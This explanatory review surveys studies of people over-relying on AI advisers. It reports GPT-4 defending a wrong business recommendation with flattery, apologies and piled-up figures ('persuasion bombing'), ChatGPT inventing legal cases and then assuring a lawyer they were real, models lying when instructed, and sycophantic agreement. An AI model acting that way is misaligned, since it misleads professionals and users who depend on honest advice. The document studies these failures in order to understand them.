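Each participant first answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions had definite answers that people often get wrong. In one, participants had to work out on which day a jar of sourdough starter is half full if the starter doubles in size every day and fills the jar on day 10 (the answer is day 9). Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie, but told participants only that it might not always be correct.

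In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. During the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about, and the adviser always disagreed with them. Participants adopted its answer 95 per cent of the time if it had always been right, 80 per cent if it had been right half the time, and 61 per cent if it had always been wrong. Given how unsure they were, about 40 per cent would have switched by guessing.

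Participants adopted the fifth answer 76 per cent of the time when it was true and 82 per cent of the time when it was false, which is not a clear difference. Their accuracy on that question was 51 per cent before the conversation and 47 per cent after it, but their average confidence rose from 21 to 76 per cent.

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students, who never saw the correct answers. The adviser's record then had no effect. On the fifth question, participants adopted an always-right adviser's answer 90 per cent of the time and an always-wrong adviser's answer 89 per cent of the time.

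The third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion harder. It ended with the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues randomly chose which participants saw the correct answers along the way. They also gave about half of the participants a one-line hint instead of a conversation, which named a particular option as correct without giving reasons. After a conversation, 42 per cent of participants gave up their right answer, compared with 17 per cent after a hint.

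| Share who gave up a right answer on the last question | Adviser right on the first four | Adviser wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answers shown | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, correct answers not shown | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, correct answers shown | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, correct answers not shown | 19% | 16% |

Each figure in the table comes from 39 to 61 people, and the gap between 38 and 48 per cent could easily be due to chance.

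### Learning whom to trust

Seeing the correct answers taught participants how far to trust the adviser. It made them less likely to give up a right answer to an adviser that had been wrong (21 per cent instead of 48), but more likely to give one up to an adviser that had been right (67 per cent instead of 38). Trusting an adviser after four right answers out of four is reasonable, and the perfectly rational user whom Guo and colleagues imagine would probably do the same. But occasional mistakes are harder to catch when an adviser has earned its reputation, as with a pharmacist's AI adviser that has been right for months.

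Participants trusted the adviser before they had seen how accurate it was. In the first experiment, they adopted the always-right adviser's answer in 80 per cent of disagreements on the first question, and this rose to 95 per cent by the fourth. The rate for the always-wrong adviser fell from 56 to 35 per cent over the same questions. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, neither rate changed systematically. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in a language model and lose it only when they see evidence of its mistakes.

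Some participants seem to have noticed mistakes without acting on them. In the second experiment, participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how often the adviser had been wrong. The always-wrong adviser averaged 4.0 and the always-right one 3.0, although participants followed both equally. In the first experiment, participants rated the always-wrong adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 but still adopted its last answer 61 per cent of the time. They also could not tell whether it was making honest errors or following an instruction to mislead them.

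Earlier experiments with human advisers had more encouraging results. As Jones and colleagues recount, Yaniv and Kleinberger and later Pescetelli and Yeung found that people could learn which advisers were good without seeing the correct answers. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants did so by trusting advisers who confidently agreed with them, which works if the person is usually right before hearing advice. Jones and colleagues removed this clue by choosing opening questions so that each participant had already answered half of them wrong and the adviser disagreed with the participant on half.

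If an adviser keeps contradicting things an expert knows to be true in her own field, it is probably a poor adviser. This clue is weakest on the questions she most needs help with, because she doesn't know their answers. Feedback from practice is also slow and hard to interpret. When a patient on warfarin is given an antibiotic and then bleeds, the pharmacist may not hear about it for days, and the antibiotic may not have been the cause.

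### Better discrimination and readier acceptance

The first four questions of the third experiment can show whether conversation helps people recognise a right answer, because some participants heard arguments for true answers and others for false ones. The last question can't be used for this because the adviser was always wrong on it. Jones and colleagues counted how often participants who received no feedback adopted the adviser's answer when it differed from their own. The researchers had not planned this comparison. They do not calculate d′ (discrimination) or c (acceptance tendency), but both can be calculated from the published rates using the signal detection formulas.

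| | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81% | 48% | 0.93 | −0.41 |
| Hint | 25% | 32% | −0.21 | 0.57 |

Conversation made participants much more willing to accept the adviser's answer, which is why c fell by about one, and better at telling true answers from false. Participants who saw hints instead mostly ignored them and could not tell true from false; their slightly negative d′ means they accepted a few more false hints than true ones.

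The balance between these effects depends on how often the adviser is right. With two options, a user who rejects a false answer ends up with the true one. At the rates in the table, conversation leads to more right final answers than hints do as long as the adviser is right in at least 23 per cent of disagreements. But users also accept 48 of every 100 false answers after conversation, compared with 32 after hints. For someone whose main task is to stop dangerous errors, getting better at telling true answers from false ones does not make up for accepting answers more readily.

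The gain in telling true answers from false ones may also be smaller than it looks. On these questions, the adviser that argued for true answers always had the perfect record, so the comparison mixes the effect of an answer's truth with that of the adviser's record. The record alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because it made no difference on the last question when participants received no feedback. Yet the gap was small on the first question (participants accepted 65 per cent of true answers and 59 per cent of false ones) and grew over the next three, which looks more like an effect of repeated dealings with the adviser than of the answers.

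The first conversation avoids the problem because the adviser does not yet have a track record. Across all four experiments, participants adopted 82 per cent of the true answers and 60 per cent of the false ones in their first disagreement with a language model (d′ = 0.66, c = −0.58). Conversation therefore still seems to let people tell true answers from false ones to some extent, although they lean strongly towards accepting any answer.

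Participants were better at telling true answers from false ones when they had been more confident at the start. Jones and colleagues combined the first and last questions on which an answer's truth was independent of the adviser's record. They estimated that true answers had an advantage of about one percentage point among participants who had been 50 per cent confident, and about 17 points among those who had been 90 per cent confident. Most of that difference came from people whose initial answer was right. The model would persuade an estimated 82 per cent of them to give up a right answer they held with 50 per cent confidence, and 60 per cent to give up one they held with 90 per cent confidence.

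This is mildly encouraging for experts, who should more often be both confident and right in their own field. In these experiments, 45 per cent of answers given with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. However, participants who rated their own knowledge of physics, logic or probability more highly were no harder to persuade, even though they answered more questions correctly. Only 3 per cent of the ratings were "advanced", so the result is weak evidence about physicists. People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

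### How a conversation can expose a wrong answer

The transcripts show that conversation helped partly because the model sometimes gave up the answer it had to defend. It did so in 8.0 per cent of the conversations in which that answer was false, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it was true. It gave up more often when the participant disagreed with it at the start. The sourdough question accounted for nearly half of these cases, probably because anyone who works backwards from day 10 can see that the jar was half full the day before. In disagreements, 8 per cent of participants adopted the answer the model had been defending when it gave up, compared with 71 per cent when it did not.

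The model gave up too rarely to explain most of participants' ability to tell true answers from false ones. Across the combined questions, participants adopted 81 per cent of true answers and 71 per cent of false ones, and the second figure rises only to 73 per cent when the conversations in which the model gave up are excluded. The model also used less mathematics and cited scientific principles less often when its answer was false. An attentive user might notice that an argument lacked a calculation, but the analysis cannot show whether anyone did.

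Other features of the conversations were associated with acceptance, whether or not the answer was true. When the model flattered participants in its first message, the odds that they would adopt its answer were about two and a half times as high. Flattery was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the difference. About half of the participants' conversations included probing, such as a request for evidence or a hypothetical case, and fewer than a third included open disagreement. Longer conversations were associated with slightly less persuasion in the second experiment, but length made no difference in the third and fourth.

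These results come from a model instructed to persuade. An ordinary AI adviser has no instructions to defend its mistakes, and in the experiments with challenges it often gave way. Questioning may therefore expose more errors in practice than it did here, but it may also lead an ordinary adviser to abandon correct answers, which this model almost never did.

### Reasons or the chance to reply

The hint gave no reasons, so the gap between 42 and 17 per cent combines the effect of hearing an argument with the effect of being able to reply. A fairer comparison would give the fixed-answer group a written argument. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this with political opinions in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. Most then talked with a language model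 that tried to persuade them towards one side, while some read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model.

A written argument from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and one from GPT-4.5 moved them by 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved opinions by 2.94 and 3.60 points more than the written arguments did. Conversation was thus about one and a half times as persuasive as a written argument. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, it was about two and a half times as persuasive as a bare hint. The two scales measure different things, but the comparison suggests that much of the gap between conversation and the hint arose because the hint gave no reasons.

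Even the smaller advantage may come from the number of facts in a conversation rather than the chance to reply. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, long enough to include many more facts than a 200-word message. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable claims in their conversations and found that the versions of the model that made more claims also persuaded more. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Of the eight strategies they gave the models, an instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, ahead of telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values.

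One version of GPT-4o was more persuasive but less accurate when instructed to use information. It made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62 per cent of them were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The errors do not seem to have made it more persuasive, because another model did not become more persuasive when told to make things up. Still, a long, detailed reply can seem well supported even when a third of its details are wrong.

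Not every experiment has found that conversation persuades more than text. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 argue against the views of about 3,700 Americans on immigration or on teachers' politics in the classroom. A six-turn conversation was not clearly more persuasive than a single generic message, although both moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The experiments were large enough to detect a two-point difference, so they would probably have detected an advantage as large as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found. The results may differ because the older model supplied fewer facts, or because opinions on these two subjects are harder to move.

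Conversation can change how a person feels about facts even when the facts stay the same. In another study, *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) presented the same five arguments and five facts about recycling or public transport as an essay, a chatbot conversation or a text-based game. Participants rated the chatbot best, and it did most to convince them that the topic was important. But how much people felt they had learned poorly predicted what they remembered. Those who played the game thought they had learned less than those who read the essay, yet scored higher in a quiz the next day.

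These studies narrow down why conversation persuades, but they can't show whether a chance to reply helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Political opinions have no right or wrong answers, and all of Alavi and colleagues' arguments pointed in the same direction. Testing this would require a version of Jones and colleagues' experiment in which one group read a full written case for the true or the false answer and another group could question it.

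### Explanations that users could explore

Designers of explainable AI had hoped for years that interaction would help users tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Programs that learn from data have no rules like MYCIN's to translate into explanations, so researchers built methods that analyse a prediction after the program has made it. One ranks the facts that influenced the prediction, and another finds the smallest change to those facts that would have reversed it. Since users want to know different things, designers put several methods on one screen, called a dashboard, and let each person choose.

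Researchers next let people ask for explanations in conversation. Slack and colleagues built TalkToModel, a program that answers typed questions about a prediction. According to *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, most participants preferred it to a dashboard, and people who used it also made better decisions. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) The three researchers then tested whether such conversations lead to appropriate reliance.

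In one study, 306 people, most of whom had no background in machine learning, each judged ten loan applications. They first decided alone whether each applicant was creditworthy. They then saw the prediction of an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time, and could change their decision. One group saw only the prediction, and a second also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation. A third group could get the same explanations by pressing buttons in a scripted chatbot. A fourth used a similar chatbot whose script also referred to the reasons each person had given for their first decision. The last group could type any question to a chatbot based on GPT-4, which fetched the explanations and put them into words.

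| Group | Average time | Switched when wrong and the AI was right | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 22 minutes | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 34 minutes | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted chatbot | 52 minutes | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Scripted chatbot with the user's own reasons | 45 minutes | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 62 minutes | 48% | 11% | 63% |

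Every kind of explanation made people more likely to give up a right answer when the AI was wrong. The GPT-4 group did worst, keeping only 11 per cent of its right answers in such cases. This was significantly fewer than the dashboard group kept, even though the GPT-4 group spent nearly twice as long on the study. Only the scripted chatbot made people significantly more likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right. Accuracy did not differ measurably between the groups. The AI made only three mistakes in the ten applications, so the figures for keeping a right answer are based on few cases per person.

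He and colleagues suggest that the explanations gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, which is the belief that you understand how something works in more detail than you do. Most people think they know how a zip works until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Similarly, a user who has asked several questions and received fluent replies may feel that she has examined the prediction, although nothing in the replies showed it to be right.

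Some of the results fit this account. People who felt they understood the system better, or trusted it more, tended to over-rely on it. The GPT-4 group was worse than the other groups with explanations at naming the facts that had most influenced the prediction. If the illusion were at work, this group should also have reported more understanding or trust than the other groups with explanations, but it did not. Tiredness after an hour of loan applications could also have made these participants accept the system's predictions more often. The illusion remains a plausible explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly.

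The conversations may also have failed because the explanations described how the system had reached its prediction, which a user can fully understand without learning whether the applicant will repay. With the sourdough question, however, a participant could check the argument by working backwards from day 10. If the pharmacist asks why the adviser rated an interaction as dangerous, she learns about its reasoning, or at least its account of that reasoning. She can also ask which enzyme the antibiotic blocks, which gets her a claim about the world that she can compare with what she knows.

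### AI advisers compared with human ones

People also defer to human advisers, so some of the acceptance in these experiments may have little to do with AI. In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues had 263 American adults take advice from either another participant or GPT-5. The human advisers received the same instruction to argue for an assigned answer, whatever they believed. Everyone saw the correct answer after each question, and the adviser was right on either all or half of the first four questions.

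Over all five questions, including those where adviser and participant already agreed, participants' final answers matched GPT-5's 83 per cent of the time and the human adviser's 65 per cent. A good record increased reliance on GPT-5 much more than reliance on human advisers. On the last question, where the adviser always disagreed, participants adopted GPT-5's answer 90 per cent of the time if it had always been right before and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent.

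The last question also shows how well participants told true answers from false ones, because half of the advisers argued for each. Participants adopted 65 per cent of the human advisers' true answers and 33 per cent of their false ones, compared with 78 and 63 per cent for GPT-5. Discrimination (d′) was therefore about 0.8 with human advisers and 0.4 with GPT-5, and bias (c) was about zero and −0.55. Participants tended to accept GPT-5's answer whether it was true or false. They may also have been worse at telling when it was wrong, but the difference in discrimination was not statistically significant.

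The human advisers lied unconvincingly, which explains part of the contrast. When a human adviser had to argue against an answer that both people had originally given, participants adopted the adviser's new answer 74 per cent of the time if it was true and 26 per cent if it was false. GPT-5 wrote messages about four times as long as the human advisers' and defended true and false answers with similar fluency. The human advisers also weakened their case for true answers by making false statements, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, in 35 per cent of those conversations. GPT-5 did so in about 5 per cent of the equivalent conversations.

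A haematologist advising a pharmacist knows the subject and believes what she recommends, so other online participants are a weak substitute for her. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used stronger human opponents, including competitive debaters, four of whom were world champions, and reports that AI was more persuasive. But these opponents were experts in persuasion, and the topics were social and political issues, so the comparison doesn't show how a clinician weighs a chatbot's advice against a specialist colleague's.

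People can also think highly of an AI adviser without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, and some decided alone. The prize was real and would be divided as the winner had chosen. The researchers truthfully told those with an adviser whether it was a person or a machine. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

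The model wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers and gave more facts and reasons. Participants rated its advice as more convincing and the model itself as more rational and trustworthy, by nearly one standard deviation on each measure. But average donations did not differ significantly between talking to the model (£25.80), talking to a person (£28.30) and getting no advice (£30.40).

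The most likely explanation is that the model mostly went along with what people already wanted. It affirmed the person's choice in 87 per cent of conversations and never openly challenged it, whereas human advisers affirmed the choice in 47 per cent. When the model suggested a donation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. But when the researchers put the decision to the model directly, without a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. Participants who found their adviser more agreeable also found it less manipulative.

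A model used to persuade people can change their behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes an experiment in which a persuasive conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than a conversation about a neutral topic did. The conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. People's opinions of an adviser are also a poor guide to whether its advice will change what they do. Participants in Maier and colleagues' study praised advice that left their donations unchanged, while many students in Jones and colleagues' study followed an adviser they had rated as unreliable.

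## Professionals faced with a wrong answer

Most participants in the experiments on conversation had no training in the subject of the questions. Professionals know more about the subject and have more to lose by accepting a wrong answer, but studies of consultants, lawyers and physicians suggest that they often accept one anyway.

### A business case beyond GPT-4's ability

In May and June 2023, the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and researchers from several business schools tested GPT-4 on 758 of the firm's consultants. The participants had good reason to try hard, because taking part in full counted towards their annual bonus and BCG told the committee that oversees their careers who had finished in the top 20 per cent.

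The researchers gave 385 consultants creative work that suited GPT-4, such as inventing a new shoe. By BCG's own account, around 90 per cent of those who used GPT-4 improved their performance. The other 373 received a case designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. It concerned Kleding, an invented clothing company with separate brands for men, women and children. Participants had up to an hour to read a spreadsheet and interviews with company insiders, then write a note telling the chief executive which brand to invest in to increase revenue. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed what its figures meant, so a careful reader of both would recommend a different brand from the one GPT-4 tended to choose.

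About 84 per cent of the consultants working without GPT-4 chose the right brand, compared with 70 per cent of those who used it and 60 per cent of those who also received a short introduction to writing prompts. Axios' *How AI can put mistakes into overdrive* describes the GPT-4 users as 19 per cent less likely to be right, but the gap across both GPT-4 groups was about 19 percentage points, a relative drop of nearly a quarter. Axios also quotes BCG's analysts as saying that even participants who had been warned about wrong answers "did not challenge its output". The introduction to prompts may have encouraged people to use GPT-4 more without helping them judge its answers.

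Graders rated the notes written with GPT-4 as more coherent, including those that recommended the wrong brand. If Kleding were a real company, its chief executive could not have spotted the bad advice from the quality of the writing.

The study randomly assigned access to GPT-4, so that access caused the extra mistakes. But roughly two-thirds of the consultants with access chose correctly, and the scores do not show whether they questioned GPT-4, ignored it or never received the wrong recommendation.

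### What GPT-4 wrote when consultants pushed back

According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Randazzo, Joshi, Kellogg and colleagues later analyzed the conversations of 72 consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output while working on the Kleding case. Validation here means much the same as probing. The consultants checked facts, pointed out inconsistencies or disagreed outright.

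Randazzo and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to defend its recommendation, and did so more strongly as the consultants kept questioning it. At first it added statistics and other information to support its original conclusion. If a consultant pushed further, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised more effort and openness, but still recommended the same brand. As the questioning continued, it used a wider mix of arguments and reassurance, until the exchange resembled a sales pitch. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

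They sorted the replies using Aristotle's three kinds of appeal. Appeals to credibility (ethos) included displays of careful calculation, apologies that treated an error as minor, and attempts to shift blame, such as "it seems you did not provide any financial data". Appeals to logic (logos) included precise-looking figures and comparisons that favoured the original recommendation. Appeals to emotion (pathos) included agreeing with the consultant's comments and describing the work as something "we" were doing together. A summary on stateofai.pages.dev gives a total of 14 tactics and quotes an example of flattery: "Your sharp eye for detail is precisely what makes this collaboration so effective."

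Published accounts of the study give several different totals, which seem to count different things.

| Figure | What it appears to count |
|---|---|
| 373 | Consultants who worked on the Kleding case |
| 244 | Those among them who had GPT-4 |
| 72 | Those with GPT-4 who tried to validate its output |
| 132 | Their attempts to do so |
| 4,339 | Prompts, probably from all 244 |

A companion study of the same case also covered 244 consultants, who could use GPT-4 as they wished, according to Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) and Skills4Good AI both give 244 as the size of the persuasion study too, and Skills4Good AI adds a figure of 132 attempts. The 4,339 prompts are unlikely to come from the 72 alone, because each person would have had to type about 60 in an hour. With 244 people, the average is about 18 each. Fortune (2026)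 reports nearly 5,000 interactions for the 244, which is roughly consistent with this.

If that reading is right, about 30 per cent of the consultants with GPT-4 tried to validate its output, about twice each. Those attempts made up only 3 per cent of all prompts. Even well-motivated professionals working on a hard case seldom tested the answer inside the conversation, though some may have checked it against the spreadsheet themselves.

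### Rhetoric and decisions

The analysis describes GPT-4's replies but is much weaker evidence of how they affected the consultants. Walsh gives no count of consultants who changed their recommendation after GPT-4 defended its own. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* says only that the volume of unrequested data and analysis could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own judgement. The accuracy figures cannot show the effect of these replies, because they compare consultants with and without GPT-4, and most of those who had it apparently never tried to validate its output.

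Randazzo and colleagues also did not compare these conversations with ones in which GPT-4 was right, or in which a consultant questioned a human colleague. When an adviser is right, the user needs it to stand firm and supply more evidence. The coding would presumably classify both sound and misleading calculations as appeals to logic. Some of the other labels also depend on context. A complaint that the consultant had supplied no financial data shifts the blame if she had pasted in the spreadsheet, but it is a useful correction if she had forgotten to.

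Skills4Good AI writes that pushback led to escalation "without exception" in the 132 attempts. Such a uniform result would be surprising for any language model, and supporting it would require a published count of final recommendations. Downes (2026) also objects that the model dates from 2023 and questions whether the business case has a correct answer. The model's age is a serious objection, since today's models are far more capable and developers have trained them differently. The doubt about the business case is less damaging because most consultants working without AI reached the same answer, though a business recommendation is more open to argument than a calculation.

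The companion study comes closer to measuring decisions. It grouped the 244 consultants by how they worked with GPT-4. About 60 per cent, whom the researchers call cyborgs, used it throughout, questioning some suggestions and accepting others. Another 27 per cent, the self-automators, handed over nearly the whole task, and 44 per cent of this group accepted GPT-4's output without changing anything. The remaining 14 per cent, the centaurs, did the analysis themselves and asked GPT-4 for specific help. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a centaur who asked how to calculate a market's growth rate, then did the calculation in Excel.

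The centaurs, who used GPT-4 much as they might have used a search engine, recommended the right brand most often, ahead of the cyborgs, who debated with it. This is suggestive, but there were only about 34 centaurs, and they chose their own way of working. People who already knew how to solve the case had less reason to hand it over. The result would also fit a simpler explanation, that doing the analysis yourself protects you from an adviser's mistake whether or not you discuss it with the adviser.

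There is better evidence that large amounts of information can persuade. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and championship debaters. The advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. These results concern persuasion in general, but they suggest that the tables and statistics in GPT-4's defence were more persuasive than the flattery.

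### Why a model may both defend and give way

GPT-4's persistence seems to contradict the experiments in which models abandoned right answers as soon as a user expressed doubt. The results probably differ partly because the types of question differed. When challenged on a trivia question, a model must either repeat or replace one short answer. A recommendation to invest in a brand rests on many figures and judgements, so GPT-4 could concede that one figure was wrong, add a new table and leave the recommendation unchanged.

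The model's response also depends on what the user requests. A consultant who writes "How did you arrive at this growth figure?" is asking for a justification, and a cooperative model provides one. If the consultant instead writes "That's wrong, it should be the children's brand", the request is for agreement, and a model trained on human approval may agree. The same tendency to comply could therefore produce both responses. Downes makes the related point that models imitate how people respond when told to validate their answers.

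*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) shows that the wording of a challenge can affect whether a model accepts it. One kind of casual challenge, labelled a "sure rebuttal", persuaded models 84.5 per cent of the time, compared with 56.1 per cent for a full rebuttal with its reasoning written out. Although more complete reasoning made formal rebuttals more persuasive, a professional who carefully sets out an objection may meet more resistance than one who simply sounds certain.

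Apologies can also make the two sets of findings look more different than they are. Lee found that a model can open with "You're right" and still keep its answer. An experimenter who records only the final choice would count that answer as unchanged, while a user who reads the first line would think the model had conceded. In the BCG conversations, GPT-4 apologized but kept the same recommendation. To tell whether her objection had made any difference, a consultant had to compare the two recommendations and ignore the tone.

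GPT-4 may also have been unable to produce a better answer. The researchers chose the case because GPT-4 could not solve it unaided, and asking it to look again gave it no new information. Tran found that small models seldom corrected a persistent mistake unless the user supplied a sentence containing the answer. A consultant who quoted the decisive interview and explained how it changed the figures might have received a different recommendation. Rerunning the Kleding conversations with different challenges would show which of these explanations matters most.

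An AI adviser's reply is hard for a professional to interpret because it may depend on how she questions the answer. A pharmacist who asks the adviser to justify trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a patient on warfarin may receive a strong case for it, but if she says the drug is wrong, she may receive an equally fluent case against it.

### A lawyer asks whether his cases are real

The court record of *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal case in New York, contains a lawyer's questions to ChatGPT and its replies. Roberto Mata sued Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart struck his knee on a 2019 flight. The airline asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz, who had about 30 years' experience, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. He asked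 ChatGPT for decisions that supported the argument, and it invented several. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the brief in March 2023.

Screenshots that Schwartz later gave the court show that he asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was a real case, and ChatGPT replied that it was. When he asked for its source, ChatGPT apologised for the earlier confusion, claimed to have double-checked, and told him he could find the case on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main legal databases. He then asked whether the other cases were fake, and ChatGPT replied that they were real and could also be found in reputable databases.

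The second reply follows the pattern that Randazzo and colleagues describe, an apology followed by the same conclusion. Schwartz was asking the source of the error to confirm its own answer. He also didn't ask for reasoning that he could have tested. Had he asked for the facts of *Varghese* and how the court reached its decision, he might have noticed that the invented opinion does not hold together. It begins as a wrongful-death claim and turns into another man's complaint that the airline would not let him board. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, called its legal analysis "gibberish".

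Schwartz did have a warning from outside the conversation. He testified that he had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it, but thought it might be unpublished or under appeal. He explained away the failed search because he trusted ChatGPT and had not imagined that it could make up a case.

Avianca's lawyers told the court in March 2023 that they could not find most of the cases Mata's lawyers had cited. When Judge Castel ordered copies, Mata's lawyers filed text that ChatGPT had generated. In June, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He faulted the lawyers for failing to check the citations and for standing by them after others questioned them, but he did not condemn the use of AI for legal research.

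### Courts after Mata

Lawyers have had ample warning since then, yet invented citations have become more common in court papers. By the end of 2025, a public database run by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred court decisions dealing with them. Many involved people representing themselves. The database includes only invented citations that someone noticed, and it does not count the lawyers who use AI without trouble.

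In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated. He had written the drafts himself, used ChatGPT to improve them, and checked the results for errors with other AI tools, but he had not read the finished briefs before filing them. The other tools were an outside check, but they missed fabrications that opening the cited decisions would have revealed.

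Judges and their staff face the same risk. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), Michael Wilner, a retired judge appointed by the court to handle evidence disputes, wrote that the authorities in one brief had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him. When he looked them up to learn more, he found that some did not exist. He ordered the two law firms responsible to pay about $31,000. Later that year, two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI tools in drafting orders that contained serious errors. Both had already withdrawn the orders.

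Wilner's account is the most useful of these for judging how much expertise helps. Despite his long legal career, he could not recognise the invented authorities on sight, because a plausible fake looks much like a real case he had never heard of. His habit of reading what a brief cites kept him from relying on them.

### Physicians and planted errors

Court cases come to light because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often professionals accept bad advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) measured this more directly in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o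 along with their usual references. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), the scoring was similar to Goh and colleagues'. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group had written them.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (points) |
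|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 |

These averages understate the effect of the planted errors because they include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the second group did as well as the first on those three cases, its first-choice diagnosis would have been right in only about 62 per cent of the cases with errors, a drop of about 29 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If those in the second group who did not consult it did as well as the group with error-free advice, the drop among those who read the flawed advice would have been about 41 points.

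That is a large effect on trained physicians who were free to ignore the tool. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether their course helped. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT-4o helps or harms physicians overall. An adviser that is wrong in half of all cases is much worse than the real ChatGPT-4o, and physicians who saw its unaltered recommendations scored 85 to 90 per cent. The trial measures the harm when errors occur, but not how often ChatGPT-4o makes them.

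The study also provides little evidence about questioning, because its results do not separate physicians who probed the advice from those who accepted it. The researchers planted the errors in recommendations that the physicians could read. A physician who asked an ordinary ChatGPT-4o about a planted error might well have received a correction, since the model had not made that mistake itself.

Text alone can also sway finance professionals. Takayanagi, Takamura and colleagues (2025), in *Can GPT-4 Sway Experts’ Investment Decisions?*, found that persuasive analyses written by GPT-4 affected the decisions of both amateur and professional investors. A changed decision is not necessarily worse, so this shows influence but does not establish over-reliance.

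### When expertise protects

Expertise seems to protect people most when it covers the exact point on which the answer is wrong. The two medical students who asked ChatGPT about the age limit for a juvenile disease had much less experience than Schwartz, but they knew which fact to ask about. Schwartz had mostly practised in state courts, and he was working on a question that combined aviation law with bankruptcy. A professional's general training may not cover the narrow question she takes to an adviser.

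The warfarin case shows the same limit. A pharmacist who knows that trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole strengthens warfarin's effect would immediately reject an answer that called the combination harmless. But she might not notice a wrong figure for how soon to repeat the blood test, because it looks like the kind of detail she consulted the adviser to learn.

Professionals can do well outside their own field if the work lets them see mistakes. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 573 BCG consultants, who were given data science tasks that were outside their skills and that ChatGPT could not solve by itself. Consultants with access to ChatGPT and training in its use scored higher on three tasks than those without, but lower than professional data scientists. The Kleding case was also beyond the model,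 but GPT-4 made consultants less accurate on it. One plausible reason for the difference is that faulty code often fails or produces an absurd number, while a bad recommendation to a chief executive reads as smoothly as a good one.

Confidence protects experts from wrong answers less dependably than knowledge does. Jones and colleagues found that people were somewhat harder to talk out of a right answer when they had felt sure of it, but an expert who is confident and wrong could resist a correction for the same reason. Confidence in the tool makes people more likely to accept its wrong answers. Schwartz, for example, took a missing case as a sign that the databases were incomplete.

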